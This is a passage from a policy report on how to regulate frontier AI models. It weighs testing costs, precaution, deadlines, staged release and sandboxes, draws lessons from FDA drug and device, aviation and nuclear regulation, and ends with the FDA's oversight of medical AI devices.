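|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $23.5 billion | $21.7 billion |
| 0.5% | $21.5 billion | $21.3 billion |
| 1% | $19 billion | $20.7 billion |
| 5% | −$1 billion | $16 billion |

Testing a model that is certainly safe costs $2.15 billion on average: $1 billion from the month of delay and $1.15 billion from the risk of wrongly failing the model. In this example, developers would gain more from a test that never failed safe models than from one that took no time, although they complain mostly about delay. A total ban has a value of zero, so it is better than testing only if q is above about 19%.

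The main difficulty is that nobody can measure q for a new kind of model. Reasonable people could put it at 0.1% or 1%, and the two figures lead to opposite decisions.

This disagreement also creates a problem for lawsuits. Suppose a developer knows it would have to pay for all the harm, but believes that q is 0.1%. It will release the model immediately, although a regulator that believes q is 1% would want a test. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, prove more generally that making developers pay for the harm they cause leads to the right decisions if developers and society agree about the risks, but that optimistic developers expect to pay less and so take too many risks. A tax could correct for this only if officials knew what each developer believed, and developers would have a reason to pretend to be more worried than they were, because more worried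 developers would pay less tax.

### Repairs and irreversible harm

The result depends heavily on what happens after a failed test or a bad release. Each row of the next table changes one assumption.

| Change to the example | Testing pays when q is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56% |
| The test wrongly fails 1% of safe models instead of 5% | 0.32% |
| The developer can make any failed model safe in two more months | 0.28% |
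| The developer can withdraw an unsafe model in time to limit the harm to $50 billion | 9.5% |
| Nobody can withdraw the model, and the harm reaches $5 trillion | 0.05% |

Strict regulation harms the public less if developers can repair failed models. The regulator should therefore explain why a model failed and test the repaired version quickly.

Reversibility makes an even bigger difference. A company cannot recall an open-weight model, and deaths are irreversible however it released the model. The probability needed to justify a test falls by more than 99% between the last two rows of the table. So a regulator that cannot estimate q may still learn a lot by asking whether anyone could undo the release.

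Reversible decisions are also a good way to learn. Viscusi and Zeckhauser give the example of a patient who needs treatment in two successive periods. One treatment is known to work half the time, and the other is new, with a success rate that could be anything from 0 to 100% and averages 50%. Starting with the new treatment and switching if it fails gives an average of about 1.08 successes, compared with 1 for using either treatment in both periods, so the whole advantage comes from being able to switch.

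They conclude that the FDA should be more willing to approve drugs with uncertain risks, and that an agency which almost never has to withdraw an approved drug is probably too strict. That rule is sensible when each mistake does limited harm and the regulator can correct it, but it would be a bad rule for AI models that might cause a catastrophe, because a single mistaken approval could lead to one.

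### Precaution or permission as the default

When officials cannot estimate the risk, the law needs a default rule. Under the precautionary principle, uncertainty about a serious danger does not excuse failing to guard against it. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference, contains a moderate version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens. Stronger versions require a developer to show that a product is safe before releasing it.

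Caution can also cause serious harm, which is a problem for the strong version of the precautionary principle. Sunstein argued in the 2005 book *Laws of Fear* that, taken literally, this version forbids every option, including regulation. For example, if a regulator blocks a model that would have found flaws in hospital software, criminals may find them first, so nobody can prove in advance that blocking the model is safe.

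Delaying adoption may not reveal much about AI's harms. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that if harms become known only through real use, faster adoption is generally better because it exposes them sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, instead assume that society learns about the risks as time passes, and find that gradual adoption is best. Each assumption holds for some dangers. Researchers can study whether a model helps people make a virus without releasing the model, but they may need millions of real conversations to find out whether it makes lonely people lonelier.

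The rival default is permissionless innovation, the title of a 2014 book by the policy analyst Adam Thierer. On this view, people should be free to try new technologies unless there is strong evidence of serious harm, and the law should deal with most problems as they arise. This approach has worked well for much ordinary software, because a bad app usually harms few people and its maker can fix it within days.

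The weakness of this approach is that a society waiting for strong evidence may get it only from a disaster. In the example above, one $500 billion disaster would cancel the benefit of almost 21 models.

Permission is the better default for the great majority of AI models and uses, where mistakes are small and reversible, but precaution is better for the few models that could help with biological weapons or escape human control. Developers of those models should have to provide evidence of safety before release, and the regulator should have to weigh what the public loses from any delay.

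### Who gains and who bears the risk

The worked example adds up everyone's gains and losses, which can hide an unfair distribution. Suppose q is 0.1%, so that immediate release has the higher expected value. The $24 billion of benefit goes to 50 million customers, or $480 each. The disaster would cost the million residents of one city $500,000 each. The release has a net expected value of $23.5 billion, but each resident faces an expected loss of $500, and those who are not customers get nothing in return.

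Economists sometimes call a policy an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Here they could, because paying every resident $500 would take only about 2% of the benefit. But the residents are no better off unless somebody actually pays them, and money can't compensate people who die.

Medicine has a stricter rule for individual patients. Viscusi and Zeckhauser imagine two people with the same illness and a familiar drug that scores 70 overall. A new drug is equally likely to score 58 or 80, so the first to try it can expect 69. The second can then take whichever drug turns out better and expect 75. The two do better on average if one of them tries the new drug, but medical ethics does not allow a doctor to give a patient a treatment expected to be worse for someone else's benefit.

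No society could require everyone's consent for every risk. Aircraft fly over people who have not agreed to it, and such a rule would ground them all. These risks are more acceptable because they are small, most people also benefit from flying, and elected governments set the safety rules. A developer that decides by itself how much risk to impose on the public meets only some of these conditions. That is a reason for a public authority to decide instead, even if it would sometimes reach the same answer as the developer.

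Delay also puts people at risk without their consent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom presses this point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), which concerns AI far more capable than people. About 170,000 people die every day, and such an AI might cure most diseases and stop ageing. Bostrom supposes that people now have 40 years left to live on average, and would have 1,400 if the AI worked. If x is the chance that it kills everyone instead, launching it raises life expectancy when:

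(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. Bostrom therefore compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal disease.

The figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If people gained only 20 years, for a total of 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety improves with time and a short pause before full deployment is often best. These models also count only people alive today. In *Astronomical waste* (Bostrom 2003), he concluded that utilitarians who count all future people should care far more about safety than speed.

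The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent, because a patient accepts the risk for himself, while a company would accept it for everyone. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the case for speed abhorrent. He is 58, and in *Full speed ahead* he observes that Amodei has more influence than almost anyone over whether Häggström lives to 65.

### Deadlines for decisions

A regulator can reduce the harm from both errors if it decides quickly and can still reverse its decisions. If q is 1% in the worked example, the test is worth doing as long as it takes less than about 2.8 months. A legal deadline would stop officials from taking longer simply because delay is safer for their careers.

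The rule for missed deadlines is just as important. Suppose the month passes without a result and the developer may then release the model, as OpenAI's June plan would allow. The public has lost a month of benefits and learned nothing, so the expected value is $18 billion, less than with no test at all. If the regulator instead gets one extra month and finishes the test, the expected value is $19.7 billion. This supports Khan's suggestion of a limited extension when the testers run late.

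Deadlines can also lead to careless decisions. Congress gave the FDA deadlines for reviewing drugs in 1992, and approvals began to cluster just before them. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. For those approved just before a deadline, the odds that the FDA later added its most serious warning were 3.27 times as high, and the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. The deadlines may still have been worthwhile if patients got good drugs much sooner. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine, in *Prescription for Error?* (2008), that Congress should pay for enough reviewers instead of relying so much on deadlines.

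A government could also limit the total delay to AI development, but it might then be unable to keep its promises about safety. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a government that caps the monthly risk of catastrophe and also promises to delay progress by no more than a year. In his scenario, which relies on forecasters' judgements, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the cap without further safety research. To meet the cap, researchers would have to halve the risk almost six times, which would take at least 17 months even if the company used all its computing power for safety.

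Development would take 18 months at full speed and the government allows 12 more, so the company has 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises. Nobody has measured how productive it is, so a government should say in advance which promise it would break.

### Staged release and sandboxes

In a staged release, a few people get the model first and others follow if nothing goes wrong. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Guerreiro and colleagues would let the regulator require staged release for risky models. The regulator would cap the number of users in the first stage, then use the evidence from that stage to approve a wider release or order a withdrawal. In their model, this gives the best result for society even if the regulator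 does not know what the developer believes. Staged release works only if the first stage can be reversed, so it does not suit open-weight models, which cannot be recalled once their weights are public.

The regulator should set a firm cap on growth, not just tax it. A developer may keep finding results that are good enough for it to continue, even when a regulator with the same evidence would stop. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo 2024) shows that the harm in such cases can be unlimited without a firm cap. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo 2026) proves that a cap that rises over time, at a rate that depends on the evidence, gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know how the developer learns or how far it disregards harm to others.

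A small first stage can easily miss a rare danger. If something goes badly wrong once in ten million uses, a trial with a million uses has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. Carefully chosen users also won't behave like criminals, so the regulator would still need experts to attack the model.

The regulator must also be willing to act on the results of the first stage. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on companies that adopt AI, treats a pilot as valuable only because it improves a later decision. Similarly, if nobody has the power to stop the second stage, staging a release only delays it.

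A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product on a limited number of customers while the regulator supervises the test and relaxes some of its rules. Britain's financial regulator introduced one in 2015, and Guerreiro and colleagues report that more than 50 regulators have since copied the idea. The EU's AI Act also provides for sandboxes. They are especially useful to a start-up that cannot afford a full application for a product that may not work.

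A sandbox could excuse a developer from some paperwork in return for letting officials watch the trial. It should never excuse a developer from isolating its test computers, since that was the safeguard that failed in 2026. The regulator should publish its reasons for admitting each company, or officials could use the sandbox to do favours.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date ends a rule unless legislators or officials renew it. This is useful for AI because thresholds go out of date quickly. It also makes supporters of an old rule show that it still works.

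But a good rule with an expiry date can lapse just because Congress is deadlocked, and companies that dislike it may wait for it to expire instead of complying fully. It would be safer to give the regulator permanent powers to inspect developers and stop dangerous models, and to put expiry dates only on technical details such as thresholds and lists of tests. The regulator could then replace those details without a new law.

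Some rules could also adjust between reviews. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows from banking rules that make banks hold more capital when lending grows quickly. Developers would need stronger safeguards when AI capabilities rose quickly, and could relax them in calmer periods. Officials would review the system for reporting dangers at least once a year, and could revise it sooner if a new kind of danger appeared. But developers should not relax safeguards against biological weapons just because progress slows.

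## What drug, device, aviation and nuclear regulation did to safety and innovation

Supporters of an AI regulator often point to how safe flying has become, while opponents point to the medicines and nuclear reactors that regulation may have prevented. Economists have tried to measure both effects for half a century. The best evidence is on drugs and medical devices, because the FDA has changed its rules several times and researchers can compare results before and after each change.

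### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Thalidomide was a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness around 1960, mainly in Europe. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children.

A 1938 law required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but let them start selling it if the agency did not act within 60 days, or at most 180. Thalidomide could have gone on sale this way in the early 1960s. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey prevented that by repeatedly returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the clock each time, until news arrived from Europe that the drug caused birth defects. OpenAI's June plan would likewise let a company release an AI model if the regulator did not act in time.

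Some Americans still took thalidomide because the company had given it to more than 1,000 doctors to try on patients, and the law barely controlled such trials. At least 17 American babies had birth defects as a result.

Congress responded with the 1962 drug amendments, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA gained control over trials in people, and a drug was no longer approved automatically if the agency failed to object. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) recounts that the amendments grew out of Senate hearings about overpriced drugs of doubtful value, and that they would probably have failed without thalidomide. A safety disaster therefore led to a law that was largely about effectiveness. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so requiring proof of effectiveness would not have kept it off the market. The control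 over trials better addressed what had gone wrong in the United States.

### The fall in new drugs

Companies in the United States introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs whose active ingredient nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

Peltzman estimated how many new drugs there would have been without the amendments, using a model in which companies develop more drugs when they expect a bigger market. He fitted it to data from 1948 to 1962 on prescriptions and spending on doctors. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, about 25 more than actually appeared, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments. He then compared the value of the missing drugs with the money patients no longer wasted on useless ones. He estimated a net loss equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10% on drug purchases. His article left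 out the effects on safety, so this figure doesn't count any injuries the amendments prevented.

Peltzman's model uses only 15 years of data and includes only demand factors. If anything else made drugs harder to develop after 1962, its effect is included in his estimate of the law's effect. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, list several other possible causes. Companies might already have found the easiest drugs. Thalidomide might have made doctors and companies more cautious even without a change in the law, and advances in toxicology made testing more expensive.

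All of these would have affected Britain too, but Britain did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. Grabowski and colleagues therefore compared how many new drugs each country's industry discovered per dollar of research. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70 the number fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain, which suggests that American regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. Their more detailed models gave a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, which would account for more than a third of the total increase in cost.

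The true effect could be larger, because this estimate assumes that regulation caused none of the British decline. Britain began safety reviews in 1963, and British companies also had to satisfy the FDA to sell in the United States. However, the comparison is less reliable because it includes only two years of British data from before the amendments.

The harm to patients depends on how good the missing drugs would have been. Expert ratings that Peltzman collected suggested that fewer than 10% of new chemical entities were ineffective, both before and after 1962. But by 1984 the FDA's review of products that had reached the market before the amendments had found 1,051 out of 3,443 ineffective. Both figures can be right, because many of the ineffective products were combinations of older ingredients. The law was meant to remove these too, but a count of new chemical entities leaves them out.

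It also leaves out the value of better evidence. *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a reply to Peltzman, argues that patients and doctors often cannot tell from experience whether a drug works, so they depend on trials. Without a minimum standard, companies that run cheap, poor trials will drive out those that run good ones.

The amendments clearly made new drugs more expensive to develop. Peltzman also claimed that they explain the whole decline, which probably overstates their effect.

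### Faster reviews and one very harmful drug

By the 1980s, critics usually complained that the FDA took too long to approve good drugs. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life because drugs reached them sooner.

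To estimate the harm, they looked at the drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons. They blamed the deadlines for every withdrawal and assumed that none of these drugs had helped anyone. Even so, they found a loss of at most about 56,000 years of life, which they called an extreme upper bound.

The bound was probably far too low. Philipson and colleagues took their figures for side effects from a database of voluntary reports to the FDA, which misses most of them. They counted 1,349 deaths from Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker, Merck, withdrew in 2004 because it caused heart attacks. A 2005 study in *The Lancet*, led by the FDA scientist David Graham, used the medical records of Californian patients. It estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44% of those cases were fatal, the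 lower estimate would mean about 38,700 deaths. Philipson and colleagues assumed that each person who died lost 16.2 years of life, so the total loss would be about 627,000 years, twice their highest estimate of the gain from faster reviews of all drugs.

An FDA official dismissed Graham's estimate of deaths as the product of a mathematical model. The agency might also have approved Vioxx without a deadline, in which case only part of the harm, or none of it, should be counted against the deadline. But Vioxx was one of the drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*, and Carpenter and colleagues found that such drugs had more safety problems later. They also found that an urgent drug was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month of review, when its deadline fell, as in the fourth. There was no such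 peak before deadlines were introduced. The FDA disputed an early version of the safety finding, citing its own figures, which showed a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers rechecked their work and stood by it.

The harm from one widely used bad product can outweigh the benefits of many years of good decisions. An unusually good product can likewise make up for many years of bad ones. *Peltzman Revisited* found that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. A regulator's average speed and accuracy are therefore weak evidence of whether it does more good than harm.

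### A different standard of proof for each disease

Drug agencies usually accept a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass its trial by luck. The figure is a statistical convention and is normally the same for fatal and mild diseases. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates what the figure should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States.

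Their method weighs a false approval against a false refusal. In simplified form, it minimises:

p × α × A + (1 − p) × β × R

Here p is the probability that the drug is useless, α is the chance that a useless drug passes, and A is the harm from approving it, mainly through side effects. β is the chance that a good drug fails, and R is the harm to patients who then go without it. The full version also counts the patients who receive an ineffective treatment during the trial. The researchers based the harms on national data on how much death and disability each disease causes.

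For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best value of α was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual standard was too lenient. An earlier version of the paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), reported single figures for several diseases. The table adds how each would affect good drugs in a trial of fixed size that misses 20% of them under the usual standard.

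| Disease | Chance that a useless drug passes | Chance that a good drug fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% | 1% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% | 3% |
| Heart disease from high blood pressure | 8.1% | 8% |
| Any disease, usual standard | 2.5% | 20% |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% | 29% |

The calculation assumes that the share of useless drugs is fixed, but companies with weak drugs would have more reason to apply if one useless drug in four could pass. Approving more useless drugs could also make it harder to find patients for trials of better ones. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but the case for accepting more risk when patients have no good alternative is convincing.

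### What happened when device rules changed

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. A high-risk (Class III) device generally needs clinical evidence and formal approval, at an average cost of $75 million. A moderate-risk (Class II) device usually has to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale. That process costs $24 million and takes ten months. Makers of low-risk (Class I) devices generally just register their factories. The cost figures come from a survey of 204 mostly young companies, which may have had reasons to exaggerate.

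The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device, such as soft contact lenses, to a less strictly regulated class. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) used four decades of patents, insurance claims and safety reports to compare the types that moved with similar types that did not.

| Move | Innovation | Companies entering the market | Serious adverse events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class III to Class II | Patents and FDA submissions up 140–315% | First-time device makers up 600% | No significant change |
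| Class II to Class I | Modest rise in patents | First-time device makers up 72% | Significant fall |

Small and inexperienced companies increased their innovation most. After moves to Class I, the price of outpatient procedures that used the devices fell by 32%. Earlier estimates in a Cato Institute summary (2023) were a tenfold increase in new entry for the first kind of move, a 200% increase for the second, and a 40% fall in prices. The estimates differ, so the direction of these results looks more reliable than their size.

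Rogers attributes part of the surprising drop in serious adverse events to lawsuits. FDA clearance used to give companies a defence in court, which they lost when a device moved to Class I. Safety improved mainly at large companies, which cannot easily escape a big judgment through bankruptcy. When a later group of devices moved to Class I, after the defence had disappeared, safety did not detectably change. These results are good evidence for Shavell's argument that liability can replace regulation when the firm can pay and victims can sue.

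However, these were established devices, and the FDA chose one large group partly because it had caused few reported injuries. Rogers also finds that moving a device to a more lightly regulated class while people are still discovering how it fails can increase risk. The results are a good argument for relaxing rules as evidence accumulates, but they do not show that new, poorly understood products can do without review.

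New kinds of device also face longer delays. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2016) found that the first device of its kind spent 34%, or 7.2 months, longer in the approval process than the next one, which works out at about 28 months instead of 21. Stern estimated that the delay cost at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. The novelty of the technology made little difference. Much of the delay seems to have come from uncertainty about what evidence the FDA wanted. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, later applicants got approval about 40% faster in nine cases where the agency published formal guidance. Nine cases are not many, but clear guidance is an inexpensive way to save time that does not require the regulator to accept weaker evidence.

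### Aviation and the 737 MAX

Between 1968 and 1977, airline passengers worldwide had about one chance in 350,000 of dying each time they boarded a plane. Between 2018 and 2022 it was about one in 13.7 million, according to research led by Arnold Barnett at MIT. Flying became almost 40 times safer while the number of passengers grew greatly.

Regulation was only one cause. Engines, navigation and weather forecasting also improved, and airlines have a strong commercial reason to avoid crashes. These causes are hard to separate because every country with a large airline industry regulates it in a similar way, so there is no equivalent of Rogers's comparison group.

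In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and publishes the causes. It does not write the rules, so it can freely criticise the aviation regulator, the FAA. Since 1976, pilots have also been able to report their own mistakes to NASA confidentially and with some protection from punishment, so the industry learns from thousands of near misses as well as from crashes.

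The Boeing 737 MAX shows how certification can fail. The FAA has long allowed manufacturers' employees to do some certification work on its behalf, because it lacks the staff to check everything. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this authority, and an FAA office of a few dozen people supervised them.

The MAX had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing originally planned for MCAS to move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees, then increased the limit to 2.5 degrees. The safety analysis that FAA engineers had received still described the weaker version. The FAA also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, without knowing how much it had changed.

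In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, a flight-control program, on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for the same reason, killing 157 people. China and the European Union grounded the plane before the FAA did.

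The 737 MAX crashes show that a regulator needs its own staff to review the most dangerous features, and that companies should have to tell it about any important change made after the safety analysis. Congress moved in this direction in December 2020, when it restricted delegation for critical design features. The crashes do not prove that delegation is always a mistake, since most aircraft certified with the help of manufacturers' employees have been safe. The FAA also had the power to ground the MAX after the first crash and did not use it, a problem that more legal authority would not have solved.

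### Why Americans stopped building reactors

Critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in 1975, often say that it stopped the construction of nuclear power plants in the United States. The first reactor to enter service after beginning its licensing under the NRC was the third unit at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, in 2023.

The timing weakens this claim, because utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, including many ordered before the NRC existed. Electricity demand grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made borrowing expensive for a plant that would take a decade to build.

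More recently, utilities have failed to build most of the reactors they had the NRC's permission to build. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 reactors at eight sites, but utilities finished only the two at Vogtle. These cost about $35 billion, up from an original estimate of $14 billion. In South Carolina, utilities abandoned two others in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Cheap natural gas made most of the rest unattractive.

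In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the construction costs of American nuclear plants. They found that expenses such as engineering and supervising workers caused more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, which is meant to hold in radiation after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explained only part of this. At recent plants, workers completed as little as one-thirteenth of the work the industry had expected in the same time.

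In 2016 Jessica Lovering and colleagues compared the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose steeply in the United States but fell by about half in South Korea between 1971 and 2008. South Korea also had a safety regulator, but the country built the same designs repeatedly. But the South Korean figures came from the industry, and investigators later found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for some reactor parts, so some of the savings may not have been genuine.

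Regulation added to the cost of building American nuclear plants, especially when the rules changed during construction. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, builders had to redesign and sometimes rebuild parts of unfinished plants. In 2009 the NRC required new reactors to withstand the impact of a large aircraft, and the designer of the Vogtle reactors had to alter a building it thought it had finished designing.

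The NRC made reactors more expensive, but it did not stop construction by itself. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Quicker decisions may help, but they will not make construction workers more productive.

Building fewer reactors also led to more deaths. Pollution from coal plants kills people every year, while no member of the public is known to have died from an accident at an American commercial reactor. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide since 1971 by replacing fossil fuels. A nuclear regulator that considers only radiation would overlook the deaths caused by burning fossil fuels instead.

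### Which lessons apply to AI

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, suggest borrowing from aviation, drug and nuclear regulation. The FAA's certificates could be a model for permission to train or release an AI model. Staged oversight like the FDA's, which runs from laboratory work to monitoring after sale, would involve the regulator early. The NRC's requirement to build in protection against accidents could become a requirement to isolate test computers and stop models from being copied out of the company. Mark and Scher also warn that normal administrative procedure may be too slow for AI.

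If a drug sells under patent for 12 years, a ten-month review takes up about 7% of that time. The same review would take up 42% of the useful life of an AI model that is replaced by a better one after 24 months. An AI regulator that copied the FDA's timetable would therefore destroy much of the value of the products it reviews.

Approving an AI model might not need to take as long as approving a drug. Drug trials are slow mainly because side effects take time to appear in people, while many tests of an AI model take days. The increase in development costs that Grabowski and colleagues found is therefore a poor guide to what approval would cost in AI. Still, any fixed cost for each product leads to fewer products. Rogers's results suggest that small companies would suffer most, which supports exempting weak models.

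Stern's finding about guidance should also hold for AI, because developers would prepare better applications if they knew what evidence the regulator wanted. But nobody has yet agreed on how to test for some dangers, such as loss of control, so early guidance might be wrong and the regulator would have to revise it often.

That does not justify waiting until the science is settled. Controlled trials became standard for new drugs partly because the 1962 amendments required them. The argument about poor trials driving out good ones applies strongly to AI, because a developer can choose the tests that make its model look safest. Setting a minimum standard for tests may be one of the most useful things an AI regulator could do.

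The FAA has to certify factories as well as aircraft designs, because a factory can build a good design badly. Software can be copied perfectly, so an AI regulator could approve one copy of a model and know that the others are identical until somebody modifies them. But any flaw is also in every copy, and millions of people may be using the model within days, whereas the harm from Vioxx built up over five years on the market. A developer can withdraw a model from its own computers much faster than Merck could recall Vioxx, so monitoring after release could work well, except for open-weight models.

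Isakov and colleagues' method does not work for a general-purpose model as a whole. They can accept more risk from a pancreatic cancer drug because the patients who take it also stand to benefit. The same AI model may help a dying patient, a student and a hacker, and its worst dangers fall on people who never use it. A regulator could still vary the standard of proof by use, and set a strict one for abilities that threaten everybody.

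Rogers's most encouraging result, that safety did not suffer when rules became lighter, applies least to frontier models. The result depends on long experience with a product and on lawsuits against companies that can pay, and neither condition clearly holds for new AI models. It is more relevant to older models. If a model has been used for a few years without serious harm, a regulator could reasonably move it to lighter rules, unless it has an ability that stays dangerous however well people understand it, such as helping to make a virus.

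Aviation's practice of learning from failures is well suited to the 2026 break-ins. A confidential system for reporting near misses would have warned other developers about misconfigured test computers. The practice is much less useful against a catastrophe, because aviation became safe by learning from hundreds of crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people.

The 737 MAX case is the closest match to current AI proposals. Under the FRONTIER Act, private verifiers would do much of the checking and would depend heavily on what developers told them. A developer can also keep training a model after an evaluator has tested it, much as Boeing strengthened MCAS after describing it to the FAA. The law should therefore require a new assessment after any change that could significantly increase a model's dangerous abilities.

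Nuclear power shows the risk of changing rules partway through a project. A frontier training run takes months and can cost more than $100 million, so changing a rule halfway through could waste much of that work. Unless there is urgent danger, the regulator should apply new technical requirements to the next model rather than the one in training.

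## How medical AI is regulated and how well patients are protected

Medicine already has a regulator that checks AI products before companies may sell them, which is what many people want for frontier models. Most of these products are narrow tools, such as software that looks for signs of disease in a scan, so they are much easier to test than a general-purpose model. If approval works for any kind of AI, it should work for these tools. In the United States, the FDA's reviewers find many faults in companies' tests, but they often clear a product without knowing whether it will improve patients' health.

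### When software is a medical device

In September 2026, DeepHealth announced that the FDA had cleared its Chest XRay software, which marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). DeepHealth built the software on a foundation model, a large model that is trained on broad data and that developers can adapt to particular tasks.

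The FDA can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device, which roughly means that its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that Congress narrowed this definition in 2016 to exclude software for hospital administration, keeping patient records, storing or displaying data, and encouraging a healthy lifestyle.

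Congress also excluded some decision-support software, which recommends a diagnosis or treatment to a health professional. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or continuous signals such as a heart trace.
- It works with ordinary medical information.
- It advises a professional, not a patient.
- It explains its advice well enough for the professional to check it.

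DeepHealth's product analyses X-rays, so it is a device however well it explains itself.

### The three routes to market

The FDA treats most AI devices as moderate-risk (Class II), so they usually reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one. As evidence for software that reads scans, companies often compare its findings with those of experts on a stored set of images. Some also test whether radiologists do better with the software than without it.

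If no similar device exists and the risk is low or moderate, the company can use the De Novo route. The FDA then creates a new category and sets conditions for it, and later products can claim to be equivalent to the first one. In 2018, for example, the agency authorised software that alerts a stroke team when a brain scan suggests a blocked artery. It has since granted 85 more clearances in the same category.

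A high-risk (Class III) device needs full approval.

| Route | What the company must show | Authorisations to June 2026 | Share | Median review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Equivalence to a device already on sale | 1,553 | 96.2% | 134 days |
| De Novo | Reasonable safety and effectiveness for a new type of device | 40 | 2.5% | 264 days |
| Full approval | Safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical evidence | 21 | 1.3% | 349 days |

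The FDA granted 18 authorisations for AI-enabled medical devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025, so FDA regulation has not stopped the industry from growing. About three-quarters of authorisations are for radiology. The total of 1,614 includes updated versions of the same product, and Alshahrani (2026) estimates that they cover about 1,195 distinct devices. The counts come from Alshahrani's *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. The review times come from *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* and cover devices authorised by mid-2024.

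Clearing a new device because it is equivalent to an older one saves time, but it can preserve a weak standard, since the older device may have been cleared the same way. Alshahrani cites research that traced many AI devices back to products that contained no AI. A company can follow every step correctly even if no one has shown that the original product helped patients.

### Changing an algorithm after clearance

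Companies often want to retrain their software on new data or adapt it to another brand of scanner. A significant change to a cleared device normally requires a new application. Since 2022, however, US law has let companies include a predetermined change control plan in the original application. The plan describes the changes a company intends to make and how it will test each one.

Suppose a chest X-ray program works with two brands of scanner. The company's plan for future updates might allow it to add a third if the program still finds 90% of abnormalities on 1,000 new images, with no more false alarms than before. If the FDA accepts the plan and the program passes, the company can release the update without another application. The company could not use the plan to let the program issue diagnoses without a radiologist, because that would be a different product.

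The tests in the plan have to be chosen carefully. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. But for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, the share barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. A plan that tested only cancers found at screening would have made the update look like a general improvement.

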